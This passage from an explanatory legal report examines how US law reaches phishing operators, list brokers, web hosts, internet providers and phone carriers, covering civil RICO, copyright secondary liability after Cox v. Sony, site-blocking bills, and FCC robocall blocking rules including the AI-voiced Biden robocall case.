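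A broker who sells phone numbers to anyone for a flat fee is only a supplier, even if some customers turn out to be thieves. But a broker who knows the numbers are for a toll scam and takes a share of the money has probably agreed to further the scam, even without giving orders.

| Defendant | Rental version | Managed version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kit seller | Sells to 500 separate customers; liable only if it knowingly helps with the fraud and the other elements are met | Runs the enterprise; the clearest RICO defendant |
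| List broker | Supplier | Conspirator, if it knew about the fraud |
| Affiliate who robbed the driver | Liable for its own fraud, probably outside RICO | Conspirator, and perhaps also a junior operator |
| The other 499 affiliates | No connection with the driver's loss | Liable only if they knowingly joined the wider scheme |

A defence lawyer could reasonably object to the last row. In the managed version, an affiliate who stole $8,000 might be held responsible for $4 million in losses caused mostly by people the affiliate had never met. Courts can limit this by asking what each affiliate agreed to. Renting the same software as other affiliates shouldn't count as agreeing to their thefts.

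### Injury and treble damages

Under 18 U.S.C. § 1964(c), anyone "injured in his business or property" by a RICO violation recovers three times the damages plus the cost of the suit, including a reasonable lawyer's fee. The driver who lost $400 could claim $1,200, and all 10,000 drivers together could claim $12 million. Courts generally hold RICO defendants jointly liable, so the driver could collect the full $1,200 from any defendant able to pay.

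If all 5 million texts violated the TCPA, damages at $500 each would come to $2.5 billion, and people who lost nothing could claim. Under RICO those people would get nothing, because damages are three times the plaintiff's loss. RICO's penalty is much smaller than the TCPA's, but it lets the plaintiff collect from more people. In the deterrence condition set out earlier, the TCPA raises the penalty S, while RICO can raise the reachable assets A by adding the operator's assets to the affiliate's. That helps only if the operator has assets a court can reach, and an operator abroad also raises separate questions about how far RICO applies.

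RICO does not cover purely personal or emotional harm, but in *Medical Marijuana, Inc. v. Horn* (2025) the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a person can sue for a business or property loss that results from a personal injury. Douglas Horn, a truck driver, took a hemp product advertised as free of THC, the intoxicating substance in cannabis. He failed a drug test, lost his job and sued the makers. The lower courts had disagreed about whether he could recover for a job loss that began with something entering his body. In the Supreme Court's example, a gas station owner beaten in a robbery cannot recover for pain, but can recover for the loss of the business if the injuries force it to close.

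They left open whether a job counts as "business" and whether every loss of money is an injury to "property". Money stolen from a driver's card is an easy case, but the victim of a sexual deepfake has a much weaker claim. Humiliation is not recoverable, and a lost job may or may not be. The victim must also show predicate acts. Threatening to publish the image unless paid is extortion, which is on the list of predicate acts, but publishing it out of spite generally is not.

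The loss must also follow directly from the crimes, and the justices stressed in *Horn* that foreseeability is not enough. The driver's claim is strong on this point because the text led straight to the theft. But if a bank refunds the $400, the bank bears the loss, and lawyers can argue over whether that loss is direct.

### Pleading and injunctions

A RICO plaintiff must set out most of this in the complaint, before gaining the right to see the defendants' records. Federal rules require fraud claims to give specifics, such as who made which false statement and when. Someone who has only one text message and a Telegram username will struggle to describe an enterprise, and even a bank with lawyers can fail. *RICO Strikes Out Again in the Commercial Division* (2026) describes a New York suit by Bank of India against the jewellery business Anaya Gems and others, based on an alleged customs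 fraud and diversion of assets. The judge found that the second amended complaint still described separate frauds and no continuing unit, and dismissed the conspiracy claim as well.

Operators abroad often don't appear in court to make these objections. The court then generally accepts the facts alleged in the complaint as true, though it still has to decide whether they amount to a violation. A plaintiff can therefore win on a theory of the enterprise that nobody has challenged.

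Injunctions may be more useful than damages against such operators, but appeals courts disagree on whether private plaintiffs can get them. Section 1964(a) gives courts the power to "prevent and restrain" violations, as quoted in Counsel Stack's *Civil remedies*. Section 1964(b) lets the Attorney General bring proceedings, and 1964(c) gives injured people treble damages without mentioning injunctions. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, concluded in 1986 that private plaintiffs can't get injunctions. The Seventh Circuit, in Chicago, held in 2001 that they can, because 1964(a) doesn't limit who may ask courts to use that power. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, agreed in 2016.

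The Ninth Circuit has the tidier reading of § 1964(c), but the other courts have a good answer, which is that the Attorney General also needs § 1964(a) to get a final injunction, since § 1964(b) mentions only temporary orders. If § 1964(a) authorizes final injunctions for the government without naming it, it can do the same for private plaintiffs. Plaintiffs can often avoid the problem by adding a trademark or computer-fraud claim, because RICO leaves other federal and state remedies in place.

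### Is civil RICO overused?

Critics complain that RICO, a law against organized crime, is misused in ordinary business disputes. Wire fraud is such a broad crime that lawyers can describe many broken deals as racketeering. A defendant who loses owes triple damages and the plaintiff's legal fees, and the accusation itself harms the defendant's reputation. Pillsbury's *Supreme Court RICO Decision*, a law firm's note on *Horn*, quotes a warning about the "almost inevitable stigmatizing effect" of merely making the claim. A company may settle a weak case to avoid both the stigma and the risk of a large judgment. Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting in *Horn*, wrote that the majority's approach could move many ordinary injury cases from state law into federal court.

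The majority in *Horn* accepted that plaintiffs use RICO to sue ordinary businesses more often than mobsters, but replied that the pattern and directness requirements screen out many weak claims and that only Congress can narrow the statute. In *H. J. Inc.*, the Supreme Court had already reviewed the 1970 debates and found that Congress made the statute broad deliberately. Senator McClellan, a sponsor, had said that no effective law could reach organised crime's commercial activities without also catching other people. In 1995 Congress barred most RICO suits over securities fraud, but the Congressional Research Service's *RICO* reports little agreement on further reform.

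The complaint that RICO is overused is much weaker when applied to a phishing operation, which is close to what Congress had in mind. But the same definition of an enterprise applies to every defendant. If renting the same software made 500 strangers into one enterprise, a lawful software company could be accused of belonging to an enterprise with its worst customers. Courts therefore have good reason to require a rim, meaning a connection among the customers themselves, even when the defendants are plainly thieves.

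### Conspiracy law and other countries

Ordinary civil conspiracy is the simpler alternative to RICO. In most American states, a plaintiff has to show that two or more people agreed to commit a wrong, that one of them acted on the agreement, and that this caused harm. All of them are liable for that harm. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove an enterprise, a pattern or a listed crime, and can recover for emotional harm if the underlying wrong allows it. However, damages are normally not tripled, and each side usually pays its own lawyer. The driver would still have to prove an agreement, so the 499 other affiliates would be no easier to hold liable.

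Other countries rely more on criminal law. Italy punishes membership of an association of three or more people formed to commit crimes, and has a separate, harsher offence for mafia-type groups that use intimidation to exert control. In England and Wales, section 45 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 punishes people who take part in activities that they know, or reasonably suspect, will help an organised crime group. Section 45 could cover a list broker who had good reason to suspect the customers but no part in running their operation. *Reves* would protect the same broker from liability under section 1962(c). Unlike RICO, these laws do not give victims triple damages.

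English law also has a more direct way to prosecute the kit seller. Under the Fraud Act 2006, it is a crime to make or supply an article knowing that it is designed for use in fraud. The prosecutor would have to prove what the seller supplied and knew, but not that the 500 affiliates were connected to each other.

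## When is a company liable for what its users do?

A phishing kit has hardly any use except fraud, so its seller has little excuse, but the web hosts and phone companies in a toll scam sell services that nearly everyone uses lawfully. Suppose a web host rents space to a customer for $20 a month, receives 100 complaints that the customer's site is breaking the law, and does nothing. Whether American law makes the host liable depends on the kind of wrong and on how much knowledge or intent the law requires.

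A company may want a customer to break the law, know that the customer is doing so, deliberately avoid finding out, or have good reason to suspect it. Its knowledge may also be general or specific. Every phone company knows that some of its customers are criminals, but it may know nothing about a particular caller. Courts have examined these differences most thoroughly in copyright cases.

### From the video recorder to Grokster

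The US Copyright Act does not state when one party is liable for another's infringement, so judges developed the rules. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) traces them to a 1911 ruling against the maker of a silent film of *Ben-Hur*. By 1971 the courts had settled on two forms of liability. A company is vicariously liable if it can supervise the infringer and profits directly from the infringement, even if it doesn't know about the infringement. It is liable for contributory infringement if it knows about the infringement and induces or materially contributes to it.

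In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax, a home video recorder, because buyers were copying television programmes. Sony won by five votes to four after Justice O'Connor, who had at first leaned towards the studios, changed her mind. The Court held that selling a product is not contributory infringement if the product is capable of substantial lawful uses, and it counted recording a programme to watch later as one. Sony knew that some buyers would infringe, but it couldn't tell which ones and had no contact with them after the sale.

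Napster had continuing contact with its users through its central index of their songs. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2001 that Napster could be liable for contributory infringement if it learned of specific infringing files and failed to stop them spreading. It could also be vicariously liable because it didn't police its users, even though it could search the index and bar them.

Grokster and StreamCast tried to avoid the same result by distributing file-sharing software that needed no central index. They could not control what people did with it, and the Ninth Circuit ruled that *Sony* protected them. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court disagreed, because *Sony* did not require judges to ignore evidence of a company's intent. Both companies had gone after former Napster users, neither had tried to develop filters, and both earned more from advertising as use of the software grew.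 A company that distributes a product to promote infringement is liable for the infringement that results. But the Court added that knowing about infringement would not be enough, and neither would failing to filter without other evidence of intent.

Lower courts continued to base companies' liability on knowledge. Under a 2007 Ninth Circuit ruling, a computer service was liable if it knew that specific infringing material was available on its system, could take simple steps to prevent further damage, and kept providing access.

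### The copyright safe harbour

Congress had already given internet companies a way to avoid this kind of liability. Section 512 of the copyright law, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), created safe harbours for carrying traffic, storing temporary copies, hosting users' material and linking to material.

To keep its protection from liability, a host must remove infringing files promptly once it knows about them or receives a valid notice. It also loses that protection if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. A host doesn't have to search for infringement, and courts have held that only knowledge of specific infringing material triggers the duty to remove it. Companies that only provide internet access have no takedown duty because the files are on their subscribers' computers.

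Every company that wants protection, including an access provider, must adopt and reasonably implement a policy of terminating repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". The scheme is voluntary, and failing to meet its conditions does not make a company liable. A copyright owner still has to prove infringement in the ordinary way.

### Cox v. Sony

Cox Communications sells internet access to millions of subscribers. *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that Sony and other record labels sent Cox 163,148 notices about alleged infringers in 2013 and 2014. The notices identified BitTorrent users by their IP addresses. Cox had a 13-strike policy that began with polite warnings and ended with termination. Over two years, it terminated 32 subscribers for repeat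 infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.

The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, had ruled in an earlier case that Cox did not qualify for the safe harbour because it had not reasonably implemented its policy. At the labels' trial, the jury found Cox liable for vicarious and contributory infringement and awarded just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works, or $1 billion in total. Unlike most of the file sharers the labels had sued, Cox had enough assets to make an award that large worth pursuing.

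Cox appealed, and the Fourth Circuit rejected the vicarious claim in 2024. Subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online, so Cox earned nothing extra when they infringed. But the court upheld the contributory claim because Cox had traced repeated infringement to particular accounts and kept serving them to avoid losing the revenue. It ordered a new trial on damages.

On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement by actively encouraging it, or that the service is "tailored" to infringement, meaning that it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Neither applied to Cox, which had sent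 warnings, suspended accounts and terminated some, and whose internet access has many lawful uses. The safe harbour didn't help the labels either, because the majority treated it only as a defence, not as a source of liability.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had ruled out other theories of liability without explaining why. They would have kept ordinary aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes infer intent when a company goes ahead despite being practically certain that a wrong will follow. Cox did not have that certainty. After three notices about one house, it would know that someone was likely to infringe there again but not who, the same problem the labels had in their suits against file sharers. Cox also served universities, hospitals, military bases and smaller internet providers, where thousands of people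 might use one connection.

The host in the example knows which customer the 100 complaints are about. Under the concurrence's approach, a court might find that the host meant to help that customer infringe, especially if it had checked the site and found the complaints accurate. Under the majority's rule, the host is not liable for contributory infringement as long as it runs an ordinary hosting business and did not encourage the customer to infringe.

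Ochoa mainly criticises the majority for treating a service like a product. Sony could do nothing about a video recorder after selling it, but an internet provider deals with its customers every month and can stop serving them. *Getting Online Copyright Right*, an essay in the *George Washington Law Review*, defends the ruling for companies that passively carry traffic. It argues that lower courts had confused the conditions of the safe harbour with the rules of liability. That is a good answer to the labels' argument from the DMCA, but it doesn't explain why a company that knows about a specific wrong, and can easily stop it, should be free to continue providing the service.

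### What remains of the safe harbour

The concurring justices warned that the majority's rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence". This seems close to right for access providers, which have little liability left to escape. Contributory infringement now requires intent, and Cox avoided vicarious liability because it charged a flat monthly fee.

Hosts still have good reason to take material down. They can be vicariously liable, and in some courts directly liable for copies on their own servers. Neither claim requires proof of knowledge or intent. The safe harbour protects hosts against both, so Ochoa expects them to keep their notice-and-takedown procedures. A host that loses the safe harbour can still argue that it never intended infringement, but that would defeat only the contributory claim.

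### How rights holders and Congress have responded

Copyright owners have begun to test the limits of *Cox*. Six days after the ruling, a federal court in California distinguished it in a case against Twitter (now X) because Cox had discouraged infringement, according to *The Cox Shock*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog. On that reading, a company that ignores all 100 complaints may be worse off than one that sends a few warnings, which is hard to reconcile with Justice Thomas's requirement of active encouragement. Ochoa also expects more vicarious claims, particularly against services that earn money from advertising. In April, the Supreme Court set aside a ruling against another internet provider, Grande, and told the lower court to reconsider the case in light of *Cox*.

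Shira Perlmutter, who runs the US Copyright Office, called the Court's quick rejection of decades of law "shocking" (Bloomberg Government, *Copyright Head Chides Supreme Court's 'Shocking' Cox Opinion*, 2026). At a Senate hearing on May 12, she described "a bit of a hole in the law" and suggested that Congress could write contributory infringement into the statute (Donaldson, *Can Congress Fill the Cox v. Sony-Sized Hole in Copyright Law?*, 2026). The music industry would support that, but the technology industry would probably oppose it and has more influence in the White House (Complete Music Update, *This may be the "moment" to rewrite copyright law*, 2026). Bercu (2026), in *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony*, denies that there is a hole, because the ruling did not tell internet providers to ignore infringement. That is correct, but the ruling removed most of the legal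 risk of ignoring it.

Congress has put more effort into a remedy that doesn't depend on fault. In written testimony for the hearing, Perlmutter (2026) asked for a power to make internet providers block foreign sites that exist mainly for piracy. Using it would not require deciding whether the providers had done anything wrong, and they would not have to pay damages. Members have since introduced two bills. Representative Darrell Issa's American Copyright Protection Act would cover internet providers, virtual private networks (VPNs, which route a user's traffic through another server) and DNS resolvers, which convert a site's name into its numerical address. The DEFEND IP Act, introduced on September 24 by members of both parties, leaves out companies that only provide VPNs.

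Van der Sar, in *Unified U.S. Site Blocking Bill Targets ISPs and DNS Resolvers*, explains how the DEFEND IP Act would work. A copyright owner first asks a federal court to declare that a site is a foreign piracy site. The operator has 20 days to respond, but the judge can act without waiting. The owner then asks the same judge to order internet providers with at least 50,000 subscribers and DNS resolvers with more than $100 million in annual revenue to block the site. The judge must consider whether blocking is feasible and effective, and whether a less burdensome measure would work. An order lasts a year, and the owner can have it updated when the site moves. Providers that comply in good faith are immune from liability.

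Public Knowledge, an open-internet advocacy group, objects that an order to a global DNS resolver would block a site for users around the world. In the EFF post *Congress Has Another Site-Blocking Bill, And This One Targets VPNs*, Mullin (2026) argues that blocking would undermine basic internet infrastructure. Supporters can point to the Copyright Office, which told senators in 2023 that, on the public evidence from abroad, such orders help reduce infringement when courts apply them properly. Neither bill would fully reverse *Cox*. The bills could cut off foreign sites that help people find pirated files, but Cox would still owe nothing for a subscriber who shares songs from a home computer. Both bills expire when this Congress ends in January 2027, and Issa and Thom Tillis, the DEFEND IP Act's lead senator, will not be back to reintroduce them.

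### Rules outside copyright

*Cox* doesn't apply directly to other wrongs. Phishing sites often copy a company's brand, and the Supreme Court's rule for contributory trademark infringement, from *Inwood v. Ives* (1982), is much stricter on suppliers. A supplier is liable if it keeps supplying someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing. Ochoa points out that this is almost the same test that the Court rejected for copyright in *Cox*, and expects defendants to challenge it.

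The FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule covers fraudulent and abusive sales calls. It forbids anyone to give "substantial assistance or support" to a telemarketer while knowing, or consciously avoiding knowing, that the telemarketer is breaking certain parts of the rule, so a company can't protect itself by leaving complaints unread. The help must matter to the calls. Under the FTC's guidance, for example, delivering lunch to the telemarketer's office doesn't count. State attorneys general relied on this rule, among other laws, when they sued the phone company Avid Telecom. A private person can sue under it only after losing more than $50,000, which excludes nearly every victim of a toll scam.

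Under CAN-SPAM, companies other than the sender can be liable for an illegal email. The Act's definitions (15 U.S.C. 7702) also cover anyone who intentionally pays or induces another person to send commercial email on their behalf, so a merchant that hires a spammer is responsible for the spam. The definitions exclude the routine carrying of messages, so the spammer's internet provider isn't responsible.

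Another section (15 U.S.C. 7705) fits affiliate marketing more closely. A business is liable if emails with false sender details promote it, it knew or should have known about them in the ordinary course of business, it expected to gain, and it took no reasonable steps to prevent or report them. Only the FTC can enforce this section. The business's suppliers are exempt unless they either own more than half of it or both actually know about the emails and expect to profit from the promotion. So 100 complaints about one affiliate's emails could make the merchant liable, but usually not its web host.

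*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) concerned an attack on an Istanbul nightclub in which an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people. A victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism law that makes people liable for aiding and abetting. The family alleged that the companies knew the group had used their platforms for years and that they failed to remove it. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies because aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and the companies had offered the group the same service as everyone else. The justices left room for a different result if a company helps a wrongdoer in an unusual way, or if some other law requires it to act.

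Section 230, passed in 1996, gives much broader protection. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, even if the service knows about it. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user posted advertisements for offensive T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received a flood of abusive calls and complained repeatedly to AOL, but the Fourth Circuit held that AOL was immune even after he notified it. The immunity does not cover federal criminal law, intellectual property claims or some claims about sex trafficking. It also does not cover content that a company helped to create, so whether it protects AI developers is unsettled.

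The table applies each rule to a company that ignores 100 complaints about one customer or, if the rule concerns a merchant, about one affiliate.

| Rule | What the company must know or intend | Liable if it does nothing? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contributory copyright infringement before *Cox* | Knowledge, plus a material contribution | Probably, if the complaints were specific and credible |
| Contributory copyright infringement since *Cox* | Intent: inducement or a tailored service | No |
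| Vicarious copyright infringement | Nothing; it needs control and a direct profit | Only with control and a direct profit; the complaints don't matter |
| Contributory trademark infringement | Knowledge or reason to know | Probably, unless courts extend *Cox* |
| Telemarketing Sales Rule | Knowledge or conscious avoidance, plus substantial assistance | Probably, if its service really helps the calls |
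| CAN-SPAM, section 7702 | Intentionally paying or inducing someone to send the email | Host: no. Merchant that pays the sender: yes, if the emails are illegal |
| CAN-SPAM, section 7705 | Knew or should have known, and expected to gain | Host: usually no. Merchant: yes, if the sender details are false |
| Aiding and abetting under *Taamneh* | Conscious, culpable participation | No, without something more |
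| Section 230 | Irrelevant | No, if the claim treats it as publisher of the customer's content |

Whether a company is liable for what its users do depends heavily on the type of legal claim. If a hosting company's customer runs a site that imitates a toll agency, the agency may have a good trademark claim against the host. A driver whose card details the site stole may have lost more, but probably has no claim against the host, because Section 230 blocks most state-law suits over the site's content.

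### Should knowledge be enough?

The gatekeeper argument also supports making companies liable for user conduct they know about, because a company can close the account of a customer whom nobody else can find or collect from. Cox could evidently close many accounts when subscribers owed it money. PBS's *Supreme Court sides with Cox in copyright battle with record labels* reported that Mitch Glazier, who heads the RIAA, said the verdict against Cox was based on "overwhelming evidence that the company knowingly facilitated theft". A rule that depends on knowledge also spares companies from monitoring everybody, since they need only respond to credible complaints.

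The objection that a provider earns too little from any one subscriber to take risks is strongest here, because a complaint is only an accusation. Suppose a subscriber pays $60 a month, or $720 a year, and copyright damages can reach $150,000 for one work. Even a 1% chance of having to pay that amount is an expected cost of $1,500. The company will do better to cut the subscriber off, even if it thinks the accusation is almost certainly wrong. If it is wrong, the subscriber and anyone else who uses the connection lose access for no good reason. Ochoa thinks the majority in *Cox* went too far, but agrees that losing internet access is a disproportionate penalty for alleged infringement. The judges in *Zeran* made a similar point about speech, reasoning that anyone could get a lawful post removed just by complaining about it.

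Much of this pressure comes from statutory damages. If the host owed only the $400 that a driver had lost, a 1% chance of liability would have an expected cost of $4, and the host could afford to keep a customer it believed. Its liability would still grow with the number of drivers robbed after the complaints arrived. Congress could also require better evidence in a notice, or give customers a chance to reply before they lose their accounts. Section 512 already lets people send a counter-notice when a host removes their material, and it makes anyone who knowingly misrepresents infringement liable for the resulting harm.

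The objection is also weaker for hosts than for access providers. Cox could not see who in a house had shared a song, and ending the service would have cut off the whole household. A web host's staff can open a fake toll page, compare its address with the agency's real one and remove the page without disconnecting anyone's home. If the 100 complaints are about that page, the host has very little excuse for leaving it up.

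## What happens when phone companies must keep illegal calls off their networks?

Phone companies in the United States have duties that web hosts do not. Congress passed the TRACED Act in 2019, after years of complaints about robocalls. The FCC then required carriers to vouch for the calls they send, help trace illegal ones, and refuse calls from companies that don't cooperate. The FCC can cut off a carrier without proving that the carrier intended a fraud or even knew about one.

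### One scam call from abroad

On May 1, 2026, three employees of Blue-Grace Logistics got calls on their personal phones from someone who claimed to work in the company's IT department and asked them to forward internal emails. The phones displayed Blue-Grace's own toll-free number. The FCC's *Notification of Suspected Illegal Traffic* (2026), a letter to the New York phone company RGTN USA, reports that GUGUcompany passed the calls to TheSwissXperts, a provider with a Swiss address, which passed them to RGTN. RGTN put them on the American network, which made it the gateway provider, the first US phone company to receive a call from abroad. The letter alleges apparent violations, which RGTN may be able to rebut.

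The system's first safeguard is signed caller ID, known as STIR/SHAKEN. Callers can easily spoof a number, making the phone display a false one. Under STIR/SHAKEN, the carrier where a call starts attaches a digital signature to the caller ID data and chooses one of three levels of trust. Full attestation means the carrier knows the customer and has checked the customer's right to use the number. Partial attestation means it knows the customer but has not checked that right. Gateway attestation means it can vouch for neither. The carrier that delivers the call checks the signature and uses the level to help decide whether to connect the call, label it as likely spam or block it.

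American rules don't require a company like GUGUcompany to sign its calls. Gateway providers have had to sign unsigned calls from abroad since June 2023, but they can usually give these calls only the lowest level of attestation. The signature therefore records where the call entered the country, which helps investigators later, but doesn't identify the caller.

As the gateway provider, RGTN could accept calls showing American numbers from TheSwissXperts only because that company was listed in the Robocall Mitigation Database, the FCC's public register of phone companies. RGTN also had to take reasonable steps to make sure TheSwissXperts wasn't sending it large volumes of illegal calls. And it had to block calls showing numbers that should never make calls, such as unassigned numbers and numbers whose owners have asked for blocking. If Blue-Grace uses its toll-free number only to receive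 calls, asking for calls that show it to be blocked would be an easy defence, although there is no single official list of numbers to block and each carrier can choose its own.

After a complaint, the Industry Traceback Group, run by the trade association USTelecom, traces the call backwards. It asks the carrier that delivered the call which company it came from, then asks that company the same question, and so on. Each company has 24 hours to reply. The trace of the Blue-Grace calls ended at GUGUcompany, which didn't respond.

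Other suspicious calls had reached RGTN through TheSwissXperts. One recording told people that Amazon had charged them $1,279.99 and that they could press one to cancel. A hoax emergency call led to the evacuation of about 500 people from a conference at a New Jersey museum. Some of the recorded calls had gone to honeypots, which are numbers that carriers keep to catch robocalls. Nobody could have consented to those calls, because the numbers belong to no customer.

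The FCC can't easily reach GUGUcompany, but it can reach RGTN. Its letter started a series of deadlines.

| Deadline | What the company must do | If it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 hours after a traceback request | Say where the call came from | The FCC can start removing it from the database |
| 48 hours after the FCC's notice | Effectively reduce the illegal traffic | Any carrier it sends calls to may block all of them |
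| 14 days after the notice | Investigate, block the calls and similar ones, and report back | The FCC can issue an initial order against it |
| The date set in the initial order | Give an adequate answer | The FCC can issue a final order, and 30 days later carriers must block all its calls |

The FCC can also cut a company off by removing it from the Robocall Mitigation Database. Every phone company must file a plan there for preventing illegal calls and promise, under penalty of perjury, to answer traceback requests within 24 hours. A company that ignores the requests has broken its promise, so the FCC can remove it after a warning and a chance to fix the problem. Other carriers may take calls directly only from companies in the database, so they must all refuse a removed company's calls, except emergency calls.

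For an operator abroad, blocking is a very different threat from a fine because it reduces the gain from the calls even if no one identifies the caller. It also makes access to the American phone network a chokepoint, although the network has thousands of entry points.

### Results so far

The best evidence that blocking can work comes from 2022. For years, Americans had been getting recorded calls about their car's warranty. The FCC attributed more than eight billion of them to a group led by Roy Cox Jr. and Michael Aaron Jones. Both men already had lifetime bans from telemarketing after suits by the FTC and Texas. In July 2022, the FCC told carriers that they could refuse all traffic from eight small phone companies that had carried the calls. Two weeks later, it ordered all US carriers to stop carrying the group's calls. The FCC later reported that auto-warranty calls had fallen by 99%,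 a drop that the court orders against the two men had not come close to achieving.

The fall was in one kind of call, and the total number of robocalls barely changed. YouMail, a call-blocking company whose counts officials often use, estimated about 50 billion robocalls in both 2021 and 2022. The Congressional Research Service reports that signed caller ID is credited with an 11% drop in spoofed, illegal and high-volume robocalls from 2021 to 2022. But the auto-warranty order took effect in the same period, so it's hard to tell how much of that drop came from signed caller ID.

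The FCC says it has removed more than 1,400 companies from the database since January 2025 (Keith, 2026, *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*). Almost all of the removals came on two days in August 2025, with 185 on August 6 and more than 1,200 on August 25 (FCC, 2025). Every company in the first group had appeared in at least one traceback. The FCC removed the second group for missing or incomplete filings. The order removing the second group also mentioned suspected illegal traffic and unanswered tracebacks, but neither was the legal basis for removal, according to *FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. Most of the 1,400 companies were therefore removed over paperwork, and some may have carried few scam calls or none.

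The eight companies that the FCC cut off on November 13, 2026, had done something more serious by ignoring repeated traceback requests. According to an August order (FCC, 2026), one of them, Advantage Investors, failed to answer 12 requests sent between February 27 and March 5, 2024, although it was required to respond within 24 hours. The FCC first warned the company in September 2025, ordered it in August 2026 to respond, and removed it in November, after which other carriers had two days to block its calls. The company stayed connected for more than two and a half years after it first failed to answer.

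The FCC can move faster. SK Teleco had originated robocalls impersonating Walmart, according to an FCC (2026) announcement. The FCC sent it a notice on December 2, 2025, issued an initial order on April 20, 2026, and cut it off on June 12. Carriers that took calls directly from it had to start blocking them within 30 days. Even so, the process took about six months, and a robocall business can make millions of calls a day.

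Carriers also face fines. Mintz's *Robocall Enforcement Continues Shift Upstream*, a law firm's summary from June 2026, reports a proposed $4.5 million fine on Voxbeam Telecommunications. The FCC alleges that Voxbeam accepted suspicious foreign calls from Axfone, a provider that wasn't in the database, and that robocalls impersonating financial institutions reached American consumers as a result. The breach should be fairly easy to prove, because anyone can look up whether Axfone was listed. Voxbeam can still contest the proposed fine.

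Americans still received 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, about 13 each. That figure includes pharmacy reminders and school closure notices, so it doesn't measure how many scam calls got through. The Congressional Research Service finds that the total often falls after a crackdown, then rises again as callers find ways around it.

### New names and text messages

A company that the FCC has removed can't file again without approval from two FCC bureaus, but its owners can set up a new company. The FCC warned one provider, Illum Telecommunication, in 2021. It then found some of the same people behind another, One Eye, and ordered carriers to block it in May 2023. By August it was warning a third, One Owl, which it linked to the first two. In May 2024 the FCC classified the network behind Illum and One Eye, which it calls Royal Tiger, as a threat to consumers. The classification was new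 and is meant to help foreign partners recognise such groups before their calls reach the United States.

The database contains hints of this. Three of the eight companies removed in November 2026 (Summit Industries, Globe Tech Solutions and Alpha Stream) all filed on April 11, 2024, and have consecutive file numbers. One person may have set up all three, or the companies may have used the same filing agent.

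Text messages are a bigger gap. STIR/SHAKEN doesn't apply to them, and the FCC doesn't require carriers to vet business senders. Texts also have no equivalent of the database, so the FCC can't delist a company for carrying toll-scam texts. Carriers must block texts from numbers that should never send any, and they can trace texts by hand after a complaint. But the blocking rule doesn't cover iMessage, WhatsApp or the newer RCS messages. Robotexts rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023. Some of that growth probably came from lawful businesses, but scammers who found calling harder could switch to texting.

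### The states' suit against Avid Telecom

In May 2023, 48 states and the District of Columbia sued Avid Telecom, an internet-based phone company, along with its owner and a vice-president. They alleged that it had carried billions of illegal calls and that the Industry Traceback Group had sent it at least 329 notices about suspicious traffic. To prove one of their claims, that Avid gave substantial assistance to illegal telemarketers, the states have to show what it knew or avoided knowing.

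More than three years later, the parties were still arguing about who had to give evidence. Avid wanted to question Maryland on topics including whether Avid knew the calls were illegal. On July 14, 2026, a federal court in Arizona refused to allow it, according to *DISCOVERY DENIED!*, a post by The Dame on the blog TCPAWorld. Avid's conduct and knowledge were the same whichever state a call went to, and four lead states were already due to answer those questions.

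SK Teleco was off the network in about six months, largely because it barely responded and the FCC didn't have to prove the company's state of mind. But a blocking order stops only the company, and the people who ran it may start another. The states' suit, unlike a blocking order, could produce damages and court orders against the owner and the vice-president personally. The two remedies would work well together if the suit didn't take so long.

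### The fake Biden calls

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, nearly 10,000 voters got a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording with AI. The calls displayed a number linked to a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. Kramer said he had wanted to warn people about AI. Within three weeks, the FCC confirmed that the robocall law's restrictions on an "artificial" voice cover AI-generated voices.

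Investigators quickly traced the calls to Lingo Telecom, the carrier that had put them on the network, and through Lingo's customer to Kramer. The FCC then pursued both Lingo and Kramer for the same calls.

| | Steve Kramer | Lingo Telecom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role | Arranged the calls | Originated and signed them |
| FCC penalty | $6 million fine, September 2024 | $1 million settlement, August 2024 |
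| Penalty per call, roughly | $600 | $100 |
| Other consequences | Criminal trial and a civil suit | Binding rules for vetting customers |

Kramer was an unusually good target for act-level liability. He was in the United States, investigators knew his name, and he admitted arranging the calls. Yet a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of every charge in June 2025. He had argued that the primary wasn't a real election because the national party hadn't approved it. A federal judge later ordered him to pay $22,500 to three voters who had sued, and he said he wouldn't. The FCC would need the Justice Department to collect the $6 million, and the department pursues few such fines.

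Lingo's violation was much less deliberate than Kramer's. It gave the calls the highest level of attestation even though the caller had no right to the number. The FCC proposed a $2 million fine and settled for $1 million. The settlement also required Lingo to check each business customer's legal name, place of formation, physical address, phone number and line of business, with supporting records. Because those checks also apply to customers who had nothing to do with Kramer, Lingo's penalty may have prevented more illegal calls than Kramer's, though it was a sixth the size. The effect is hard to measure because nobody reports the calls that a careful carrier turns away.

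The case also shows that signed caller ID checks the number but not the voice, so a scammer using a cloned voice on a properly registered number would pass. Better vetting of customers would do more to stop that caller than better signatures.

### The proposals of 2026

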